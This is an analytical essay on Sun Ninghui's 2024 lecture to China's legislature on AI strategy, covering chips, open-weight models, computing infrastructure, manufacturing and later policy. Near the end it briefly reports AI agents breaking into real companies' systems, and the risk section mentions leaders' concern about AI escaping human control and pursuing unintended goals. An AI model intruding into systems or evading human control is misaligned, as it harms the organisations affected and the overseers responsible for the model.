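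RISC-V also does not replace CUDA. Programmers stay with Nvidia because of libraries and tools built up over nearly two decades, which a new instruction set lacks. Sun recognized this and asked Chinese and foreign companies to build a common software base to international standards. Building it is the hard part of System C, because companies that compete in chips would have to pay for software that also helps their rivals.

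### What China has built since

System A is still strong in AI chips. Several Chinese companies, including Moore Threads and MetaX, sell processors designed to run customers' CUDA programs with few changes, so buyers can keep years of existing code. But Nvidia decides what goes into the next version of CUDA, so its imitators are always behind, and Nvidia's licence terms forbid some ways of translating CUDA programs for other chips. Huawei worked more independently, using its own software, then announced in August 2025 that it would open the source code, which moved a largely closed system some way towards System C.

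RISC-V has grown mostly outside the market for the largest AI chips. By early 2025, 11 of the 24 senior members of the international foundation were Chinese, according to Laoyaoba. A vice minister of industry opened a RISC-V conference in Zhuhai that November, SESEC reports. In March 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented new versions of its open system, and several companies had already built chips on Xiangshan, according to the World Internet Conference (2026).

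Chinese specialists are nevertheless cautious about RISC-V. *从技术到产业,RISC-V生态的未来发展* reports on a meeting held by the China Computer Federation, which Sun became president of in 2024. It finds the RISC-V ecosystem fragmented and its software immature. It recommends concentrating on newer fields such as AI and small devices rather than competing head-on with x86 and ARM, the two dominant instruction sets. Bao and Sun had named fragmentation as a challenge four years earlier.

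System C has done much better in models. Sun wanted companies to share open-source base models, and Chinese laboratories have since become the leading publishers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. DeepSeek's R1 brought this to worldwide attention in January 2025. In December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The Chinese models were some months behind the best public American models, and the leading American laboratories had stronger unreleased ones. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Sun was right that the gap would persist, though seven months is small for a country two or three generations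 behind in chips.

These models still rely on much of System A, so they do not amount to System C as Sun described it. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. China's open models have so far depended on American hardware, which is why the rule on remote use matters so much to Moonshot.

Commercial and political pressures also work against openness. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba, long one of the most generous publishers of open models, withheld the weights of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, in November 2026. A month earlier, the Chinese government had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports,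 but would still restrict companies that want to deploy certain models overseas. The exemptions suggest that officials value open source and want to keep it, but a developer who needs a licence before publishing has less freedom than Sun imagined. Some members of the establishment still argue for his view. According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026), Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business, said in March 2026 that it matters more which country contributes most to the world through AI than which wins the race, and that open source puts China in a position to contribute the most.

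### Computing power like water and electricity

The second choice was whether to compete on algorithms and models or on infrastructure. Sun chose infrastructure. He said 80% of China's small and medium-sized companies needed AI services that were cheap and easy to use. Each company has its own small problem, and no supplier can afford to build a separate system for each. He proposed that the state lead in providing the components these services share, much as the American "information superhighway" programme had done for internet companies.

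There were three ingredients. A national data hub would let data circulate between organisations. General-purpose large models would serve as a base on which companies build specialised ones for robots, cars or household devices. A national computing network would join data centres across the country, so that users could draw on computing power without owning the machines. Sun said this last service should meet a standard of "two lows and one high":

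- **Low cost of supply.** The total cost of chips, equipment, connections, data, calls to models, electricity and maintenance should fall far enough for small companies to afford good service.
- **Low threshold for users.** Computing power should be available on demand, like water and electricity, and developing an application for the network should be as easy as writing a web page.
- **High efficiency.** The network should have "high throughput", meaning that it serves many users at once and answers a large share of them within an acceptable time. It should also have "low entropy", meaning that its output does not collapse when jobs compete for the same machines.

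To illustrate the last idea, suppose a network can answer 1,000 requests a second and 2,000 arrive. A well-ordered network still answers about 1,000 while the rest wait, but in a badly ordered one the jobs block one another and it may answer only 300. A country short of chips has particular reason to avoid that waste, and Sun said getting "more computing" done was especially important for China.

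The terms came from Sun's own research. *一种新型信息基础设施* (Xu Zhiwei, Li Guojie and Sun, 2022) proposed a "high-throughput, low-entropy" computing network called "information high-speed rail".

The government and its suppliers have built much of the hardware. In October 2026 Sugon exhibited the Sugon 8000, which can hold more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI processors and run both scientific calculations and large models. *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026) reports that the system connects to the national network, through which Sugon says companies, universities and individuals will be able to use it. This is close to what Sun asked for, and Sugon itself grew out of his institute's computers. However, the number of processors is a poor measure of performance because it leaves out how fast each one is and how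 long it spends waiting for the others. *AI-powered computing, connectivity in focus* (China Daily, 2026) describes state telecom carriers' own large plans.

MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80% of China's new computing resources stood idle. Local governments and investors had rushed to build centres, many of them badly located or unsuited to the work customers wanted. DoNews's *对话云天励飞陈宁* (2026), an interview with the head of a Chinese chip company, opens with the question of whether the new centres will earn money or become underused assets. The idle capacity supports Sun's emphasis on price and ease of use, but it weakens the argument that building infrastructure first will attract users.

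The choice was also less clear-cut than Sun suggested. DeepSeek, a private company, competed on algorithms, cut the cost of training and running a strong model, and then gave away the parameters. DeepSeek thus supplied one of Sun's three kinds of infrastructure without waiting for the state to build it.

### AI for factories

The third choice was whether AI should serve the "virtual economy", such as finance and internet services, or the "real economy" that makes physical goods. Sun argued that American investors preferred the higher returns of the virtual economy and that American AI development had followed their preference. As evidence, he said manufacturing had fallen from 28% of US output in 1950 to 11% in 2021, and from 35% of employment in 1979 to 8% in 2022.

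Three of these figures are about right, but the 35% is too high, since manufacturing accounted for roughly 22% of American jobs in 1979. Sun also placed the decline after the subprime mortgage crisis, but manufacturing's share of output had already dropped to about 13% by 2007. A falling share is not in itself evidence of contempt for industry, because the share also falls when factories need fewer workers or consumers spend more on services. Sun's list of things that Silicon Valley had "hyped" since 2007 oddly includes deep learning and large models, whose importance he had just spent much of the lecture explaining, alongside the metaverse and blockchain.

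Sun's argument about China is stronger. China has the world's most complete range of manufacturing industries, and its factories hold data that foreign laboratories cannot collect from the web. Sun proposed concentrating investment on a few industries and turning what worked into a pattern that others could copy cheaply. He suggested equipment manufacturing, where China could extend a lead, and pharmaceuticals, where it could quickly narrow a gap. The technical problem in both is to combine AI with the physical laws that govern a machine or a molecule. Errors matter more in a factory than in a chatbot, because a controller that is wrong once in a thousand times can wreck a production line.

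Sun also said that AI's success should be judged by whether it cuts the cost of a product or an industry enough for the number of users and the size of the industry to grow tenfold, as the steam engine had done for textiles and the smartphone for the internet. This test is useful for a single product, but it cannot apply to manufacturing as a whole. China already produces more than a quarter of the world's manufactured goods, and ten times that would be well over twice current world output.

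Official policy was already moving in this direction when Sun spoke. In March 2024, Premier Li Qiang had announced the "AI Plus" programme, which promotes AI across the economy. The State Council's detailed plan of August 2025 aimed for over 70% adoption of intelligent devices and AI agents by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. It is broader than Sun's proposal because it covers consumer services and public administration as well as industry. In January 2026, eight government bodies issued a plan for manufacturing that called for 1,000 advanced industrial agents and 500 model applications by 2027. Sun judged AI by its effect on costs, but these targets measure adoption, which does not necessarily make production cheaper.

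China's chips may also be better suited to factories than to the race for the largest models. Chen Yunji, the Cambricon co-founder, is now also deputy director of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institute for industrial AI. Zhao Guangli (2026), in *陈云霁：当前人工智能正经历两个重大变化*, reports Chen's argument that as AI moves into cars, robots and industrial equipment, more computing has to happen close to the sensors, on chips with tight limits on power and cost. These chips have to be reliable and fast enough for one task, and manufacturers can make many of them with older processes that China already has.

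## What commentators took the lecture to show about Chinese leaders' thinking

Chinese media gave the lecture little attention, so most of the public interpretation came from English-language newsletters, magazines and blogs. Their writers broadly agreed on what Sun had recommended, but differed on how far his recommendations reflected the views of the leadership or the legislature rather than only his own.

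### From manifesto to briefing

Lizzi C. Lee made the boldest claim, calling the lecture a "strategic manifesto" and a "rare glimpse into the top leadership's thinking" in The Diplomat. There is a reasonable case for this. Zhao Leji, who presided, sits on the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body. The legislature chose the speaker and then published the full text, including the admission that the American lead would last a long time. It is unlikely to have done so if the leadership had objected to it. A year later, Xi Jinping told the Politburo many of the same things. Lee's reading also spread. In July 2024, Global Neighbours summarised her article as an account of "China's current AI strategy, as presented by Professor Sun Ninghui".

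*Big-picture AI strategy at the NPC*, a subscriber note from the consultancy Trivium China, likewise treated the lecture as strategy and opened with the question "How does China win the AI race?" Sun said a lot about competition with the United States, but the aim he set before presenting his three choices was affordable, reliable AI for poorer people and countries, which China could achieve without winning a race.

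Geopolitechs concluded more narrowly that the legislature took AI seriously and wanted to understand it better, though it was in no hurry to regulate. This reading needs the least evidence because it is based on the lecture having taken place, not on whether anyone in the room agreed with Sun.

Backer thought the lecture suggested the "contours" of a conversation among Chinese policymakers and expected some of Sun's suggestions to reach higher levels of government. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Chinese academics as main conduits for policy ideas and frequent advisers to senior leaders. Its example is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of well-connected experts launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The association grew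 out of concerns that a few Chinese scientists had begun to raise in the late 2010s. The experts took part in international meetings, won government support, and may have influenced what Xi said about AI risk in April 2025.

That case supports Backer's expectation in general, but it also shows how much work such influence can take. The group included a former vice foreign minister and a cabinet adviser, and it spent years on the project. Singer and colleagues also suspect that the government backed the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions. A single lecture is a much weaker way to influence leaders, and even when they adopt an expert's idea, they may have their own reasons.

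The most modest reading is that the text of a lecture shows what information and arguments reached the legislators, but not what they made of them. This reading comes from the headline on a different lecture, Tan Tieniu's 2018 talk to the same body, which the translation project DigiChina published under the title *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*.

### Where the readings depart from the text

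Lee attributes some claims to Sun that do not appear in the English translation of the lecture. Lee writes that the American restrictions were particularly harsh for "companies like Huawei and SMIC", and that Sun proposed diversifying supply chains to reduce dependence on American technology. Sun named Huawei and four other companies, but not SMIC, and he did not advise diversifying suppliers. Lee also says Sun considered the open system the most promising path, which is probably what Sun thought, though he did not say so.

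These errors are small, but they matter because the added advice is standard government policy, which makes Sun sound more like an official spokesman. The article also switches freely between Sun and "Beijing". For instance, it says that Beijing was desperate to stop being a follower, but Sun said only that China was following and would be behind for a long time.

In the first choice, Sun presented Systems A, B and C as three paths open to China, and said that different groups of Chinese companies were already following the first two. Backer misread these paths as a sequence in which China would first catch up with the United States on its own ground, then build a closed system for critical sectors, and finally export an open system meant to replace the American one. A sequence would suggest a settled plan, but Sun described a decision that nobody had yet made. That fits Backer's general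 idea of a continuing conversation better than his summary does.

Backer also traced Sun's account of large models to a "core Leninist principle", the power of collectivization, because Sun said that such models win by being big. Sun's evidence was the size of GPT-3, and the scaling laws behind the idea came from OpenAI, a US company.

### Whether publication amounts to endorsement

The Standing Committee holds these lectures to educate its members. In 2018 its then chairman, Li Zhanshu, presided over talks on the constitution and the committee's procedures and told members to keep updating their knowledge, according to China Daily's *Top legislator urges NPC Standing Committee members to improve competency via study*. Tan's lecture was also published in full, so publishing the text is not a special mark of approval either.

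The party's top leaders also hear expert lectures at Politburo study sessions. According to a translator's note to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), they meet about every six weeks to hear one or more experts on a single subject, and then Xi gives a speech. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, was the expert at the AI session on 25 April 2025. The official summary devotes one sentence to his lecture, saying that he explained the topic and made suggestions, and nearly all the rest to Xi's remarks. The full text of Sun's NPC lecture is public, but no leader's response to it is. A short summary of a Politburo session is therefore a better guide to Xi's thinking than Sun's lecture.

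The choice of subject and speaker is still some evidence of the leaders' interests. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025) says that Politburo sessions can signal which issues the leadership considers important. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* went further, saying that the choice of Zheng, a specialist in computer vision and computing architecture who had rarely discussed large models in public, suggested that the leaders' interest in AI was broader than chatbots. By the same reasoning, the organisers who invited a supercomputer designer in 2024 probably wanted the legislators to hear about computing power, but they did not necessarily agree in advance with his recommendations.

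On 11 July, eleven weeks after Sun's lecture, Wang Hongyu gave different advice about the AI Law at a conference in Beijing. Wang directs the research office of the Legislative Affairs Commission, which drafts laws for the Standing Committee. He said China should first apply existing laws flexibly, let local governments or the State Council make rules for particular uses, and pass short, narrowly targeted laws where the need was urgent. He warned against exaggerating the risks of AI and said that failing to develop was the greatest insecurity. Geopolitechs (2024), which reported the speech, pointed out that the commission has to approve such appearances, so Wang, "unlike experts and scholars", was in effect speaking for the institution.

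Sun and Wang agreed on part of the law's purpose, which was to favour research and development, but they disagreed on how soon China needed it. The committee's invitation to Sun probably did not mean that it endorsed his proposals, since Wang, its own official, publicly recommended a slower course less than three months later. Specialists relied more on Wang than on Sun. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) cited Wang's July speech and the cabinet's and legislature's plans when it reviewed what had happened to the AI Law in 2024, but it did not cite Sun's lecture.

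### For the state or for the institute

Sun opened by quoting Xi on AI as a driving force for industry and productivity, and credited the party's central leadership with promoting the integration of AI and the real economy. Tan opened with a similar tribute in 2018. Such openings are customary and give no official status to the proposals that follow.

The more specific proposals came from work Sun and his colleagues were already doing on RISC-V chips and the "high-throughput, low-entropy" network. Government money for either would have benefited their field and perhaps their own laboratories. That is no reason to doubt his sincerity, since scientists tend to work on what they think is important and then recommend it.

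The institute is part of the state, so the two descriptions of Sun overlap. The Chinese state contains ministries, academies, local governments and companies that compete for funds and promote rival technologies. A member of one of these bodies can give a lecture that is fully in line with the leadership's goals and still argue for that body's preferred way of reaching them. Readers can learn little about Sun from the parts of his lecture that repeat Xi's aims, or about Xi from the parts on RISC-V and network design.

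### What the leadership said before and after

Three later texts carry more authority than the lecture. The first is *Further Deepening Reform Comprehensively to Advance Chinese Modernization* (2024), which the party's Central Committee adopted in July 2024 at its Third Plenum, a meeting on long-term economic and political policy. Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, ranks documents of this kind among the most authoritative indications of the leadership's thinking. The second is the Politburo summary of April 2025. The third is Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (2026). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that his fullest earlier remarks on AI had come from Politburo sessions, of which outsiders saw only summaries.

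| | Chips and software | Real economy | Risk | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan, 2018 | An independent, controllable Chinese ecosystem | Integrate AI with industry, following Xi | Privacy, bias, ethics, national security | New AI laws and regulations |
| Sun, April 2024 | Three possible systems; RISC-V in the open one | AI for manufacturing and medicines | False content and untrustworthy models | One AI Law, soon |
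| CPC Central Committee, July 2024 | Secure supply chains for chips and basic software | Integrate the real and digital economies | Oversight systems for AI safety | No AI Law named |
| Xinhua, April 2025 | Master high-end chips and basic software | Use AI to upgrade traditional industries | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Faster work on laws and regulations |
| Xi, July 2026 | Open source; chips not mentioned | Upgrade traditional industries | The same systems, plus preventing loss of control | Laws and regulations; no single statute |

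All five are close on chips and the real economy. In the first and most revealing, in 2018, Tan told the Standing Committee that China was still following others in AI theory, that its researchers and companies were working separately, and that no Chinese firm was among the top ten in a ranking of AI chip companies. He urged China to learn from the American ban on sales to the telecoms company ZTE. He also wanted low-cost, openly shared AI platforms that would serve the countries of the Belt and Road. Sun made nearly all these points again six years later. But Tan thought nobody had yet established a monopoly in AI technology, while Sun said that Nvidia's CUDA had become one.

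Tan also asked for laws on AI in an earlier lecture, but the request went largely unanswered. The legislature passed statutes on data security and personal information in 2021, both of which affect AI companies, but it had still not passed an AI statute when Sun asked for one in 2024.

The lecture was a poorer guide to the leadership's views on risk, because leaders were already saying more than Sun did about AI escaping human control. According to Concordia AI, Premier Li Qiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2024 that human control over AI was a red line. Three months later, Sun listed fake videos, fraud and biased chatbots as risks but did not mention the possibility of losing control. In July, the Third Plenum called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". Official study materials on the resolution, which Xi helped to edit, grouped AI safety with biological security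 and natural disasters, and Ng says they called for forward-looking prevention.

Official language on the subject has since become stronger. Concordia AI found the main themes of the April 2025 session familiar, but thought the session's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response was more concrete about AI safety than most earlier high-level documents. Arcesati wrote in DigiChina's forum that Xi's July 2026 speech contained his first known reference to a loss of control specific to AI. She added that it was unclear whether he shared the worry, common among AI safety researchers, that systems might pursue goals their makers did not intend.

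Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group said in the same forum that while Chinese models lagged, decision-makers saw the dangers of the most powerful models as distant and thought regulating applications was enough. As the models approached the frontier, Lu said, leaders had more reason to address those dangers and to show other countries that they took them seriously. Sun spoke during the earlier period, and his focus on content and fraud fits Lu's description of it. If Lu is right, the change came from better models and had little to do with any lecture.

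### Which agreements could show influence

Many of the resemblances between Sun's lecture and later policy arose because both drew on earlier policy. Xi called for the deep integration of AI with the real economy at the 2017 party congress, and Tan quoted the sentence to the committee a year later. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science, told the China Development Forum that the government was carrying out an "AI+" action to strengthen the real economy. Yu, in *Two Sessions on AI*, found that AI+ was among the main AI themes at that month's annual meetings of the legislature and its advisory body, along with AI security and "sovereign AI". Sun repeated these ideas in April, and the Third Plenum and the Politburo did so later.

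China already aimed to protect manufacturing's share of its economy before Sun lamented the fall in that share in the United States. Its 2021 five-year plan promised to keep the share basically stable. In July 2024, a CPC Central Committee resolution promised funding to keep it at "a desirable level", but the party had been drafting that resolution since late 2023.

A little arithmetic shows why such matches count for so little. What matters is how much likelier a match is if the lecture had influence than if it had none. Suppose the chance that later party documents would praise the real economy was 98% without any influence from Sun and 99% with it. Finding the praise then multiplies the odds that he had influence by

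0.99 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 1.01,

which leaves them almost unchanged. Now suppose that the chance of a leader's speech naming RISC-V was 2% without his influence and 20% with it. Finding the name would multiply the odds by ten, and not finding it would multiply them by

0.80 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.82.

The percentages are invented, but an unusual proposal appearing in a leader's speech is still strong evidence of influence. Its absence is only mild evidence against influence, because leaders rarely name an instruction set anyway.

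None of the three later texts mentions RISC-V. The closest match on chips is the Politburo summary's call for AI hardware and software that China controls and that work together, which resembles Sun's complaint that the layers of Chinese computing did not fit together. But that complaint was common in the industry, and Chinese companies could build such a system without RISC-V. The newsletter Sinocism described the Politburo session as good news for Huawei and as evidence that China and the United States could no longer turn back from building separate AI systems. If so, policy was moving away from the international cooperation in Sun's System C.

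Xi's 2026 speech is more favourable to Sun because it encourages "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China found this commitment notable because many people doubted that Chinese companies could keep giving away models that were becoming more expensive to train and more dangerous to release. In DigiChina's forum, she attributed the commitment to the worldwide popularity of Chinese open models, which gave China a chance to make other countries depend on its technology. That popularity gave Xi enough reason to support open source, whether or not he had read Sun's lecture.

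Officials' use of Sun's vocabulary would be another possible sign of the lecture's influence. "Low entropy" and "two lows and one high" are unusual ways to describe a computing network, so an official who repeated them would probably have taken them from Sun or his colleagues. The Politburo summary calls for coordinated construction of computing infrastructure, but neither phrase appears in it or in Xi's speech.

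Sun's call for a prompt AI Law is a less clean test than RISC-V, because a draft was already on the cabinet's agenda before the lecture and Sun added only the urgency. The legislature's 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law was closer to the gradual approach that Wang had described. Wang later signalled again that China would tailor its legislation, according to MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount*. After hearing Wang in July 2024, Geopolitechs predicted that China would not enact the law for at least two to three years, and nearly two and a half years later the forecast still holds. Officials promised in 2026 to speed up the work, but by then AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, which gave officials a more recent reason to hurry than Sun's lecture.
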